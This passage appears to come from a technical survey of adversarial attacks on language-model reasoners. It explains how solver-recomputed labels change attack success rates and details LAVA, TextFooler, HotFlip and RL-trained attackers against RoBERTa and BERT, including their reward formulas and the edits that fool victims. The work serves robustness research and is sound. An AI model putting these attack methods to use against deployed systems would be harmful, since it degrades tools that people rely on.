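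Discarding the invalid successes after the search leaves a filtered rate of 12%. If the attack had instead checked each candidate during the search and skipped edits that changed the correct label, it would have found a real error in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of the examples. The original search found fewer because it often stopped at an invalid edit before reaching a valid one. Filtering afterward can therefore understate the victim model's vulnerability.

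Like TextFooler's, many actual searches are drawn towards label-flipping edits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train an attacker on sentence pairs with the reward

α · [*C*(*y* | *x*) − *C*(*y* | *x*′)] + (1 − α) · *S*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the original text, *x*′ the edited text and *y* the original label. *C* is the victim's confidence in that label, *S* is a similarity score, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the victim reasons well, its confidence in *y* should fall most when the edit makes *y* wrong, so the first term rewards those edits.

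The trained attacker replaces the most influential words until the prediction changes or it runs out of queries. On SNLI and MNLI, it cuts the victim's accuracy, measured against the original labels, to about 2% within 20 queries. Some of these successes are real errors by the victim. In one example, the attacker replaces the period at the end of a hypothesis with a "g", so that "people" becomes "peopleg", and BERT switches from entailment to neutral, although the typo doesn't change what follows from the premise. But the 2% figure alone doesn't show how many successes are errors like this and how many are edits that changed the correct label. Gaskell and colleagues trained their own attacker against recomputed labels because it might otherwise learn to produce invalid attacks.

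The similarity term limits the problem but can't remove it. An ideal similarity measure would place every text with the same label closer to the original than any text with a different label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

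Selection also amplifies scoring errors outside entailment tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attempts to make chatbots produce harmful text, where an attack counts as successful if an automatic judge flags even one output. It finds that the attack with the highest reported success rate in one comparison had the lowest rate after correcting for the judge's false alarms.

### Keeping an answer that has become wrong

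Cell *c* of the table holds the opposite error, where the correct label changes but the victim's answer doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) define this error formally for image classifiers in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. An edited input *x*\* is an "invariance-based" adversarial example if the model gives *x*\* and the original *x* the same output, but their true labels differ. They point out that a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly robust in the usual sense, since no edit can change its answer. The raw success rate of attacks on such a model is zero, while the relabeled rate equals the share of edits that flip the label.

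Jacobsen and colleagues edited pictures of handwritten digits to look like other digits while keeping the changes small by the standard measures. In a study with 40 people, one attack changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases, and another did so in 21%.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the same idea to a classifier mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on 87% of test images after any edit that changed each pixel by at most 40% of the range from black to white. On 100 images edited within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels that people gave to the edited images only 63% of the time. The attack thus had a raw success rate of 4% and a relabeled rate of 37%. The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels, many of which no longer applied after the edits.

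Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied two kinds of error in text. They call an example "fickle" if the model changes its answer although the true label stays the same, and "obstinate" if the model keeps its answer although the true label changes. In one of their MNLI pairs, the premise says that employers are still driving and the hypothesis says that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT correctly answers entailment. When "employers" becomes "employee" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral because the premise mentions only employers, but BERT still answers entailment with 99.5% confidence.

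To build fickle examples, they replaced any number of words with near-synonyms. To build obstinate ones, they replaced a single word in either the premise or the hypothesis with an antonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They left out neutral pairs because an antonym may not change their label. For the remaining pairs, they assumed, without checking each case, that the antonym flipped the label. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail. In one of their examples, the premise describes the weather as great and includes "we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't affect whether the premise entails "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, yet the antonym attack counts as a success. Labels that stay the same can therefore inflate the obstinate rate as well.

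Chen, Ji and Evans then trained models with SAFER, a method that randomly swaps words for synonyms during training, and measured both attacks on MNLI:

| Victim | Synonym attack, normal training | Synonym attack, SAFER | Antonym attack, normal training | Antonym attack, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36% | 11% | 56% | 63% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 10% | 56% | 67% |

The models became much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. Since the antonym attack was the same before and after training, unflipped labels alone probably don't explain the increase in obstinacy, though they make its size uncertain. The researchers found no significant trade-off between fickleness and obstinacy on MNLI when they inserted or removed negations instead of using antonyms. Another form of adversarial training, A2T, reduced BERT's synonym rate to 22% and left its antonym rate almost unchanged.

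Chen, Ji and Evans also trained models to keep a text's representation close to that of its synonym version and far from that of its antonym version. For BERT, the better variant of this method lowered the antonym rate to 34% and the synonym rate to 26%, so a model can reduce both errors at once. SAFER still gave a lower synonym rate.

Newer language models make a related error. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that every model tested did poorly on questions with impossible premises, because the models computed an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

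### Filtering compared with relabeling

Filtering removes the invalid attacks from the count, but it also removes every obstinate error. In the invented case, it discards all 770 label-flipping edits, including the 30 that the victim got wrong. If the victim had kept its old answer in all 770 cases, both filtered rates would stay the same, while the relabeled rate would rise from 11% to 85%.

In a theory without negation, a filter keeps only the deletions that leave at least one proof of a true query intact. The filtered rate then shows whether irrelevant deletions distract the model, but not whether the model notices that a necessary fact is missing, which is a serious gap in a test of deduction. Gaskell and colleagues found that their RuleTaker victim often failed to notice missing facts. When the attack deleted a fact at the start of a long proof, the correct label flipped but the victim's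 answer stayed the same. They suspect that the model searches backwards from the query but stops before checking the whole proof.

Filtering does require less information than relabeling. Researchers only need to know whether the label changed, and they can discard an edited text that has no clear label. To relabel a text, they need to know the new label, and a mistake in it makes a correct answer count as an error. If the only labels are true and false, researchers can infer the new label from the fact that it changed, but with three labels, two possibilities remain.

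The relabeled rate also depends on the mix of edits. In the invented case, the victim is wrong on 35% of the edits that keep the label and 4% of those that flip it. The overall rate is only 11% mainly because 77% of the edits flip the label. An attack that flipped fewer labels would give the same victim a higher relabeled rate. Reporting all four counts avoids this problem because readers can calculate every rate from them.

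### Training on attacks with outdated labels

Researchers often add successful attacks to a model's training data to make the model more robust. If they keep the original labels, invalid attacks become mislabeled training examples. In the invented case, 740 of the 820 raw successes, or 90%, would carry the wrong label.

Suppose an attack deletes the rule "If Mark is smart then John is tall" from the small theory about John, Mark, Alan and Sarah. "John is nice" is now false, but its old label is still "true". Training on this example teaches the model to accept the conclusion without the rule that supports it. This damage would not show up in the usual score, the raw attack success rate, which would be 0% for a model that learned to give the old answer after all 1,000 edits. After relabeling, the rate would be 77%.

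Experiments are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of wrong labels. SAFER training treats synonyms as interchangeable. Chen, Ji and Evans note that some are not, since "the whole race of human kind" means something different from "the whole competition of human kind", but they didn't measure how many swaps changed a label. Tramèr and colleagues found that image models trained to withstand larger edits matched people's labels for edited digits less often. But even models trained against very small edits, which are unlikely to turn one digit into another, did worse than an undefended model. Training a model to ignore small changes can apparently make it ignore important ones too, even if the training labels are right.

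Gaskell and colleagues trained their victim model on successful attacks with recomputed labels. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 96.9% on the attacked examples and from 99.3% to 99.7% on the original ones. This suggests that correctly labeled attacks can be useful training data, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the labels, because it didn't include a second model trained on the old ones.

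## Checking an edited example with a symbolic solver

To recompute the label of an edited example, researchers need the text in logical form and a solver that follows the dataset's conventions. The logical form is easy to get for RuleTaker, because its generator writes each theory as formulas before turning it into English. In an example from Clark and colleagues, "Bob is not green" comes from ("Bob" "is" "green" "-"), where the minus sign marks negation. If people wrote the text, someone must first translate it into formulas, often with a language model's help, and the translation can introduce errors.

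### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Pair the query and every sentence of the context with their formulas.
2. Make each edit twice, once in the text and once in the formulas. Deleting a sentence also deletes its formula, and swapping a word also swaps the matching symbol.
3. Check that the edited formulas are well formed, do not contradict each other and give a single answer.
4. Ask the solver whether the query follows. If the task has a third label, such as "unknown" or "neutral", also ask whether the negation of the query follows.
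5. If the label is the same as before, keep the example. If it has changed, relabel the example or discard it. If there is no clear label, discard the example and record the reason.

Running the solver on the unedited examples first makes sense because it should reproduce the dataset's existing labels. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, compared the labels of a later version of RuleTaker with their own solvers' output. About 1% of the labels did not match, apparently because of errors in converting the dataset from an earlier version.

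### A worked example

The following theory has three facts and three rules:

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anne is young. | young(Anne) |
| 2 | Bob is young. | young(Bob) |
| 3 | Bob is cold. | cold(Bob) |
| 4 | Cold people are rough. | cold(X) → rough(X) |
| 5 | Young people who are not rough are kind. | young(X) and not rough(X) → kind(X) |
| 6 | Kind people are quiet. | kind(X) → quiet(X) |

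The query is "Bob is quiet", and the closed-world assumption applies.

The solver uses forward chaining, as RuleTaker's generator does. It applies the rules repeatedly until a pass adds no new statements. The final set of statements is called a fixed point.

Negation makes the order of these steps important. If the solver applied sentence 5 at the start, before working out that Bob is rough, it would wrongly conclude that he is kind. It therefore sorts the attributes into layers and finishes each layer before starting the next. Here "young", "cold" and "rough" belong to the lower layer, while "kind" and "quiet" belong to the upper one:

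1. In the lower layer, sentence 4 makes Bob rough. Another pass adds nothing, so this layer has reached its fixed point. Anne is not among the rough people, and from now on "Anne is not rough" holds.
2. In the upper layer, sentence 5 makes Anne kind, and sentence 6 then makes her quiet. Sentence 5 does not apply to Bob, because he is rough.

"Bob is quiet" is therefore false.

Suppose an attack deletes "Anne is young". Anne is no longer kind or quiet, but nothing changes for Bob, so the query is still false. The label stays the same, and a victim model that switches to "true" has made a real error.

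If the attack instead deletes "Bob is cold", no one is rough in the lower layer any longer. Sentence 5 then makes Bob kind, sentence 6 makes him quiet, and the label changes to true. The victim is now right only if it switches its answer to "true".

The effects are reversed for the query "Anne is quiet". Deleting "Anne is young" makes it false, and deleting "Bob is cold" leaves it true. A single run of the solver produces every consequence of the edited theory, so each query does not need its own run.

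### Who counts as "anyone"

Rules such as "Anyone who is not happy is smart", from the earlier theory about John, Mark, Alan and Sarah, are badly formed in Datalog because they don't specify who "anyone" includes. The documentation for Scallop, another logic programming language, shows how to fix such rules by requiring the variable to be a person. This works if the program also lists the people.

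An edit can change the list of people if the program builds that list from the theory. The only sentence about Alan in the theory is "Alan is small". If an attack deletes it and the program rebuilds the list from the remaining sentences, Alan disappears from the list and the query "Alan is smart" becomes false. Keeping the list from before the edit avoids this side effect, and the query stays true because it doesn't depend on whether Alan is small.

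### Loops through negation

Evaluation by layers works only if the theory is stratified. A theory is stratified if its attributes can be numbered so that, in every rule, the conclusion has a number at least as high as each plain condition and strictly higher than each negated condition. In the theory about Anne and Bob, the lower layer can be numbered 0 and the upper layer 1.

Some theories allow no such numbering. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) discusses an example about a man called Dilbert, which amounts to one fact and two rules:

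- Dilbert is a man.
- A man who is not a husband is single.
- A man who is not single is a husband.

"Single" would need a higher number than "husband", and "husband" a higher number than "single". The solver cannot settle either attribute first.

One way to interpret such a theory is to find its stable models. A set of statements is a stable model if, when everything outside the set is assumed false, the rules produce exactly that set. If Dilbert is single and not a husband, the first rule makes him single and the second does not apply, so this set is stable. The set in which he is a husband and not single is stable for the same reason. The set in which he is neither fails because the rules then make him both, and the set in which he is both fails because neither rule applies. The theory therefore has two stable models, and "Dilbert is single" is true in only one of them.

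The well-founded semantics, another standard approach, gives every program exactly one model but allows a third truth value, "undefined". In that model, "Dilbert is single" and "Dilbert is a husband" are both undefined. The two approaches can also give different answers to a query. Suppose the theory adds that single people pay tax and that husbands pay tax. Dilbert pays tax in both stable models, so one could label "Dilbert pays tax" true, but it is undefined in the well-founded model.

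ProbLog, the solver that Gaskell and colleagues used, avoids the issue by rejecting such programs. It accepts only programs whose well-founded model leaves nothing undefined, as Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) explain in *SMProbLog*. A theorem in *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) states that such a model is also the program's only stable model. Any program that ProbLog accepts therefore gets the same label under both approaches.

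Other loops have no stable model. One is the earlier example in which everyone who is not happy is smart and everyone who is smart is happy.

Deletions cannot turn a stratified theory into an unstratified one, because removing a sentence never adds a dependency between attributes. Deleting "Dilbert is a man" removes the ambiguity, since neither rule then applies to him. But a deletion can activate a loop already in the theory. If the context also states that Dilbert is single, he is not a husband and there is only one answer. Deleting that statement brings back the two stable models. RuleTaker was supposed to contain no such loops, but Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug in the original checking program had left a few unstratified theories in the dataset.

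Edits that add or rewrite rules are riskier. Suppose a context states that Bob is young, rough and kind, and that young people who are not rough are kind. An attack replaces "Bob is rough" with "If Bob is kind then Bob is rough" and deletes "Bob is kind". If Bob is not rough, he is kind and therefore rough. If he is rough, nothing makes him kind, so nothing makes him rough. The edited theory therefore has no answer, although the original was stratified.

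Gaskell and colleagues, whose attack can delete facts and replace them with rules, report that loops through negation made the solver fail on fewer than 2% of edited examples. They counted these cases as unsuccessful attacks, which lowers the success rate because the failures stay in the denominator. It is sensible to give the attacker no credit for them, though, since a theory without a correct answer cannot show that the victim is wrong.

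If 300 of 1,000 attacks are confirmed successes and the solver fails on 20, the success rate is 30.0% with the failures included and 30.6% without them, so the choice hardly matters. If the solver fails on 200, the rates are 30.0% and 37.5%. The clearest solution is to discard examples that have no single answer and report how many there were, so that readers can calculate both rates.

### Closed-world and open-world labels

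Whether an edit flips a label can depend on whether the example is read under a closed-world or an open-world convention. The Allen Institute for AI (2020) publishes a version of the corrected RuleTaker data for each.

Tafjord and colleagues label a query true if it is among the consequences of the theory, and false if its negation is. If neither is, the open-world label is "unknown". The closed-world label then depends on whether the query is negated, so "Bob is rough" is false and "Bob is not rough" is true.

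The open-world version requires proof of negated conditions too, so sentence 5 applies to nobody there. The following table shows what happens in the theory about Anne and Bob when an edit deletes "Bob is cold":

| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is rough | True → false | True → unknown |
| Bob is not rough | False → true | False → unknown |
| Bob is quiet | False → true | Unknown → unknown |
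| Anne is quiet | True → true | Unknown → unknown |

The deletion changes the correct label for "Bob is quiet" in the closed world, so it is a valid attack only in the open world. Researchers who used the wrong version of the solver would therefore discard a valid attack or keep an invalid one.

Even two open-world solvers can disagree. Suppose a context states that cold people are rough and that Anne is not rough. A classical solver would label "Anne is cold" false, since she would be rough if she were cold. But Tafjord and colleagues define a fact as true only if the context states it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. No rule here has "not cold" as its conclusion, so by their definition "Anne is cold" is unknown. Such cases are probably rare in their data, given that Richardson and Sabharwal found so few mismatched labels.

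### When the premises contradict each other

An edit can also make a context contradict itself. In the open-world version of the corrected data, for example, inserting "Bob is not rough" into the theory about Anne and Bob creates a contradiction, because sentences 3 and 4 imply that he is rough. This cannot happen in the closed-world version, because its theories contain no negated facts or conclusions.

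In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, because no situation makes all the premises true and so there can be no counterexample. Both "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is not quiet" now follow from the context. A program that stops once it finds that the query follows would label both statements true.

Checking the query and its negation separately reveals the problem. Richardson and Sabharwal explain how to do this by testing satisfiability, which means asking whether a set of statements can all be true together. If the context cannot be true together with the negation of the query, then the query follows. Two such tests give four possible results:

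| Can the context and the query both be true? | Can the context be true and the query false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailment |
| No | Yes | Contradiction |
| Yes | Yes | Neutral |
| No | No | The context contradicts itself |

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, gave the last case its own label. In their dataset, LogicNLI, the answer is "paradox" if the premises prove both the statement and its negation. They wanted models to search for two lines of reasoning, which makes it harder to guess the answer from superficial patterns. They also built a second version that leaves out the paradoxes and uses the usual three labels.

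In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every query a paradox. Forward chaining uses only the rules in the context, so the contradiction about Bob does not affect Anne, but it does affect other conclusions about Bob. He is young, and the context now states that he is not rough, so he is kind by sentence 5 and quiet by sentence 6, even though the context also proves that he is rough.

After the insertion of "Bob is not rough", the labels under different conventions are:

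| Convention | Bob is rough | Anne is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic, stopping once the query is proved | True | True |
| Classical logic with a "paradox" label | Paradox | Paradox |
| Forward chaining with a "paradox" label | Paradox | Unknown |
| Halting or rejecting the example | No label | No label |
| Reporting that the problem has no solution | No solution | No solution |

Clark and colleagues rejected contradictory theories when they generated RuleTaker. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models keep their answers when someone rewrites a problem. Six of its seven types of rewriting preserve the original answer. The other type adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, and under the "no solution" convention, a model is right only if it reports that no solution exists.

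If the victim model can answer only true, false or unknown, it cannot report that the premises contradict each other. Counting any of these answers as an error would be unfair, so researchers should discard the example. If the instructions offer a label for contradictory premises, the example can stay in the test with that label.

### The cost of the check

Checking a stratified theory of RuleTaker's size takes almost no time. Clark and colleagues' theories about people use four names and seven attributes, which allow only 28 statements such as "Bob is rough". With at most nine rules and four people, one pass checks up to 36 combinations of a rule and a person. Every pass except the last in a layer adds at least one statement, so the worst case needs about 1,000 checks.

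The solver is fast enough to test edits exhaustively. For each query without a proof, Tafjord and colleagues had a theorem prover try every possible additional fact, one at a time, to find those that would change the query's label from "unknown" to "true". Across 35,213 queries about their deepest theories, they found an average of 1.2 such facts per query.

The synonym attacks take much longer than the solver. According to *LAVA*, the code repository for Gaskell and colleagues' experiments, generating the attacks and recomputing their labels takes several days because the attack programs are very slow.

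The problem becomes harder in principle when "not" has its classical meaning. The solver can no longer build a single model layer by layer and may have to search many combinations of true and false statements. Richardson and Sabharwal proved that testing satisfiability in the RuleTaker language is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Their proof uses the fact that a rule such as "If the cat is big and the cat is red then the cat is kind" is equivalent to "The cat is not big, or it is not red, or it is kind". With negations in the right places, RuleTaker's rules can express any statement that joins three such parts with "or". Deciding whether a collection of these statements can all be true is a classic NP-complete problem.

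The RuleTaker problems are far from this limit. Richardson and Sabharwal ran them through Z3, a widely used solver, and found that it had to backtrack from a wrong choice an average of 0.0 times. They also built harder RuleTaker problems, which reduced the accuracy of two trained language models from about 98% to below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. But these problems have at most seven variables, so a solver could try every combination of true and false, at most 128 in total.

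Full first-order logic, which allows unrestricted use of "all" and "some", is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. With enough time and memory, a good prover will find a proof if one exists, but if there is none, it may search forever. So when an attack deletes a premise and this removes the only proof of a query, a search that used to succeed may never end.

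Time-outs are likely to be more common among edits that flip the label. If researchers assume the label is unchanged whenever the solver times out, they keep some of the invalid attacks the check was meant to remove. Labeling every time-out "neutral" mislabels queries that have long proofs. It is safer to set a time limit in advance, try a second solver on the unresolved cases, discard any that remain unresolved, and report how many were discarded.

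*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) shows how much the rule for scoring failed runs can affect a result. GPT-4o wrote programs to solve logic puzzles about the residents of a row of houses. On puzzles with five houses and four features, its Python programs were right 62.5% of the time, while its programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, scored zero. The researchers counted the Prolog runs as wrong because they exceeded the memory limit, and marked these zeros in the results. Without that note, a reader might conclude that GPT-4o could not express the puzzles in Prolog.

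### Choosing a solver

The choice of solver depends mainly on what the formulas contain and what "not" means in them:

| Solver | Suited to | Meaning of "not" | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbLog | If-then rules in a closed world | Cannot be derived | Rejects theories without a single answer |
| SAT solver | Statements about a fixed list of people or things | Classical | Needs general rules written out for each person |
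| SMT solver, such as Z3 | Arithmetic, orderings and puzzles with constraints | Classical | May give up on formulas with "all" or "some" |
| First-order prover, such as Prover9 | Statements with "all" and "some" | Classical | May never stop if there is no proof |

ProbLog is designed mainly to calculate probabilities, but if every fact is certain, each query has a probability of 1 or 0. A SAT solver tests whether a set of true-or-false statements can be satisfied together, and an SMT solver also handles numbers and other structures. *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) notes that Prover9 cannot handle many mathematical problems that Z3 can and is sensitive to special characters in its input.

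Some systems let a language model choose the solver. *SymbolLKG* (2026) instructs the model to send arithmetic, ordering and multiple-choice problems to Z3, and proofs in first-order logic to Prover9. Problems with only simple if-then rules go to Pyke, a program for rule-based expert systems.

A classical solver can also handle closed-world data, but only with additional formulas. It could not prove that Anne is quiet from the six sentences about Anne and Bob alone, because nothing states that she is not rough. It would also need two formulas, one stating that only cold people are rough and another stating that Bob is the only cold person. After an edit deletes "Bob is cold", the second formula must change to "Nobody is cold". If the researchers forgot to update it, the solver would still treat Bob as cold and would not detect that the label of "Bob is quiet" had flipped.

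## Solver-corrected attacks on rule-based reasoning

Gaskell and colleagues used a solver to correct the success rates of two existing synonym attacks on RuleTaker models. They also used it to train their own attacker, LAVA ("Logically consistent AdVersarial Attacker"), with rewards based on the recomputed labels. To their knowledge, LAVA was the first attacker of its kind. Their study is still the most direct measurement of how many apparent successes disappear once a solver has checked the labels.

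### Three kinds of edit

LAVA can change an example in three ways:

- It can negate the query, so that "Dave is big" becomes "Dave is not big".
- It can delete sentences from the context.
- It can replace a fact with a rule that has the fact as its conclusion and other facts from the context as its conditions. For example, "Bob is cold" might become "If Bob is young then Bob is cold". If the context states that Bob is young, it still follows that he is cold, but the proof is one step longer.

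Fixed templates produce the new sentences, so they are always grammatical, and the solver ProbLog recomputes the label.

In early experiments, the attacker succeeded easily by changing most of the context. Gaskell and colleagues could not tell whether the victim model failed because it reasoned badly or because its training data contained no such texts, so they limited the attacker to three deletions and three replacements per example.

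Negating the query always flips the label under the closed-world assumption, while a deletion may or may not flip it. Gaskell and colleagues state that replacing a fact with a rule preserves the label. This is true if the new rule's conditions can still be derived, but LAVA's edits can prevent that.

### When replaced facts lose their support

In the earlier theory about Anne and Bob, the context states that Bob is young and that he is cold. Cold people are rough, so "Bob is rough" is true. Suppose an attack replaces both facts about Bob:

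- "Bob is young" becomes "If Bob is cold then Bob is young."
- "Bob is cold" becomes "If Bob is young then Bob is cold."

Either replacement alone would preserve the label, but with both, neither rule can apply, because each needs the other's conclusion. Clark and colleagues treat only the smallest set of statements that the theory supports as true, so two statements that support only each other are false. Bob is then neither young nor cold, and "Bob is rough" changes from true to false.

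Replacing facts with rules is safe if tracing the conditions back from each replaced fact always leads to facts still in the context, and if the new rules create no loop through negation. LAVA doesn't guarantee this, because it samples the conditions at random from the other facts. When an attack replaces three of a context's seven facts with two-condition rules, random sampling creates a loop among the replaced facts about 35% of the time. Some of these loops are harmless, because the query may not depend on the facts involved, or other rules may still prove them.

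Deletions can also remove the support for a replaced fact. Gaskell and colleagues print an attack in which this happened. The original context has seven facts, including "Dave is big", "Dave is smart" and "Charlie is furry". The query, "Dave is not big", is false. LAVA negated the query to "Dave is big", deleted three facts, including "Charlie is furry" and "Fiona is round", and replaced three others. Two of the new rules concern Dave:

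- Dave is big if Fiona is round and Charlie is furry.
- Dave is smart if Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry.

The original context contained two proofs that Dave is big. One was a direct statement that he is. The other started from his being smart, because smart people are furry, furry and smart people are nice, and nice and furry people are big. Neither proof used "Charlie is furry", so deleting that sentence alone would not have changed the answer. After the replacements, both proofs depend on it, so deleting it makes "Dave is big" false, but the victim answered "true".

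Checking each edit separately against the original theory would have mislabeled this example. ProbLog evaluates the theory after all the edits, so the mistaken claim about replacements does not affect the reported success rates.

### Training the attacker on recomputed labels

LAVA's attacker is a neural network that reads the query and the context. For a context of *N* sentences, it outputs 2*N* + 1 probabilities: one for deleting each sentence, one for replacing it (if it is a fact), and one for negating the query. LAVA then samples a set of edits according to these probabilities. Training the attacker requires only the victim model's output probabilities.

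Let *q*′ and *c*′ be the edited query and context, and let *ŷ* be the wrong answer to the edited example according to the solver. The attacker is trained to maximize the average, over the edits it draws, of

log *p*(*ŷ* | *q*′, *c*′),

where *p* is the probability that the victim assigns to the wrong answer. This reward is always negative, and it approaches zero as the victim becomes certain of the wrong answer.

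A sentence is either deleted or not, so gradients cannot pass from the victim's answer back through the edit. Gaskell and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from trial and error. Training makes a set of edits more likely if its reward is above the running average of past rewards, and less likely if it is below.

The original objective was the logarithm of the average probability of a wrong answer. The average of the logarithms is easier to optimize and is never higher, so raising it raises a lower bound on the original objective. It also favors consistent attacks. An attacker that always gives the victim a 50% chance of error scores −0.7, while one that alternates between 99% and 1% scores −2.3, even though both have the same average chance of success.

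The recomputed label matters because it determines which answer counts as wrong. Suppose a deletion changes the correct label from true to false, and the victim correctly answers "false" with 99% probability. Under the new label, the wrong answer is "true", so the reward is log 0.01, or −4.6. Under the old label, it would be "false", and the reward would be log 0.99, or −0.01, almost the maximum. If the running average is −2, training with the new label makes this deletion less likely. The old label would make it more likely, so an attacker trained on old labels would learn to break proofs.

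The two synonym attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, did not have this advantage. The instructions in the code repository, which Gaskell published as alexgaskell10, compute the new labels only after these attacks finish. Both attacks therefore searched for edits that changed the victim model's answer, whether or not the new answer was wrong.

### Success rates after correction

The main model attacked was RoBERTa-large, which had 99.3% accuracy on the 20,192 queries in the RuleTaker test set. Gaskell and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's answer differed from the recomputed label, so their corrected figures are relabeled success rates. They counted solver failures as unsuccessful attacks, and excluding them would raise LAVA's rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

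They also tested two untrained versions of LAVA. One gave every possible edit the same probability, and the other favored sentences that share words with the query.

| Attack | Raw success rate | Relabeled success rate | Sentence overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84% | 10.1% | 88.9% |
| HotFlip variant | 81% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Random edits | Not reported | 10.4% | 66.9% |
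| Edits guided by shared words | Not reported | 12.1% | 65.3% |
| LAVA | Not reported | 28.6% | 67.6% |

By raw success rate, TextFooler looks slightly stronger than HotFlip. After the correction, HotFlip is twice as successful.

The two rates also limit how many of the apparent successes were real. Real errors of any kind make up only 10.1% of TextFooler's attacks, so at least 88% of its apparent successes must have been correct answers to a changed theory. For HotFlip, the share is at least 73%. These shares would be slightly lower if the solver failed on some of the edited examples. They also depend on the solver treating a synonym as a new, unrelated attribute.

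LAVA's lead over HotFlip is harder to interpret because LAVA makes much larger edits, and an attack that rewrites a third of the text has more ways to cause an error than one that changes a word or two. The overlap score measures how many sentences the original and edited texts share. In a text of 19 sentences, including the query, changing a word in one sentence leaves an overlap of about 95%. Three deletions, three replacements and a negated query leave only 12 sentences unchanged and an overlap of about 69%, which is close to LAVA's average.

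Random edits are a fairer comparison because they use the same three operations as LAVA and change the text about as much. They succeed only 10.4% of the time, so training the attacker nearly tripled its success rate. The victim has weaknesses that a network can learn to find and that random changes usually miss.

In another respect, the comparison with the synonym attacks puts LAVA at a disadvantage. HotFlip and TextFooler try many substitutions on each example and check the victim model's output after each one, while LAVA's 28.6% comes from a single attempt per example.

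Gaskell and colleagues also let LAVA make 16 attempts per example and kept the most successful. Their paper gives the success rate as 47% in one place and 49% in another. Both figures are far below the 99.5% expected if each attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success. All 16 attempts failed on about half of the examples, either because the victim model was robust on them or because LAVA kept proposing similar edits.

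### How the edits work together

Removing one kind of edit at a time and training a new attacker shows which ones matter:

| Edits available to LAVA | Relabeled success rate | Sentence overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 28.6% | 67.6% |
| No query negation | 25.1% | 68.4% |
| No fact replacement | 10.9% | 80.3% |
| No deletion | 10.0% | 74.3% |

If either deletions or replacements are disabled, LAVA does no better than random edits. Its full success rate is higher than the sum of the two reduced rates, so the two edits seem to work mainly in combination. The printed attack on "Dave is big" suggests that replacements make the query depend on previously irrelevant facts, which deletions then remove. The remaining rules still mention the query, which could mislead a victim model that doesn't check whether their conditions hold.

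The 25.1% figure is the most relevant to context edits because that version of LAVA does not change the query. It is only 3.6 points above HotFlip's corrected rate.

Gaskell and colleagues trained separate attackers against two smaller victim models. LAVA succeeded 30.1% of the time against RoBERTa-base and 52.5% against DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. The researchers attribute the higher rates to weaker models being easier to attack. But DistilRoBERTa was already wrong on 24.3% of the original queries, compared with 2.1% for RoBERTa-base and 0.7% for RoBERTa-large. The attack raised each victim's error rate by about 28 percentage points.

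Of LAVA's successful attacks on RoBERTa-large, 84.4% also fooled RoBERTa-base, and 82.1% fooled DistilRoBERTa. A smaller share of the synonym attacks transferred to RoBERTa-base (64.6% for TextFooler and 55.1% for HotFlip). Gaskell and colleagues conclude that LAVA finds general weaknesses, not quirks of one model. But all three models belong to the same family and learned the task from the same data, either of which could explain a shared weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether these attacks would fool an unrelated model.

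### What the victim gets wrong

LAVA succeeded more often on queries with longer proofs. Its success rate was 19.3% for proofs that use one context sentence, 30.0% for two, and 47.4% for three or more. It never succeeded on the 20% of examples in which no fact or rule conclusion matches the query. The attacker cannot connect the context to the query in those examples, and the victim model evidently never inferred a connection by mistake. On the other 80%, the average success rate was about 36%.

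Longer proofs are easier to break, as the deletion formula shows, so the attacker has more chances to flip the label and the victim has more chances to miss the change. The victim may also reason less well when proofs are longer, and Gaskell and colleagues say that harder examples make it easier to fool. Separating the two effects would require success rates for label-preserving and label-flipping edits at each proof length.

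In the successful attacks that Gaskell and colleagues examined, the victim often made the mistake mentioned earlier of keeping its old answer after losing a fact at the start of a long proof. In the theory about Anne and Bob, for example, deleting "Anne is young" makes "Anne is quiet" false. Suppose the victim works backward from the query, finding the rule that kind people are quiet and then the rule that young people who are not rough are kind. If it stops without checking that Anne is young, it will still answer "true".

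Of the success rates defined earlier, only the relabeled rate counts this as an error.

The explanation that the victim searches backward and stops too early is a conjecture based on reading examples. Gaskell and colleagues do not report how often this pattern occurs or test whether the victim searches backward. A victim that answered "true" whenever a rule's conclusion resembled the query would make the same mistake.

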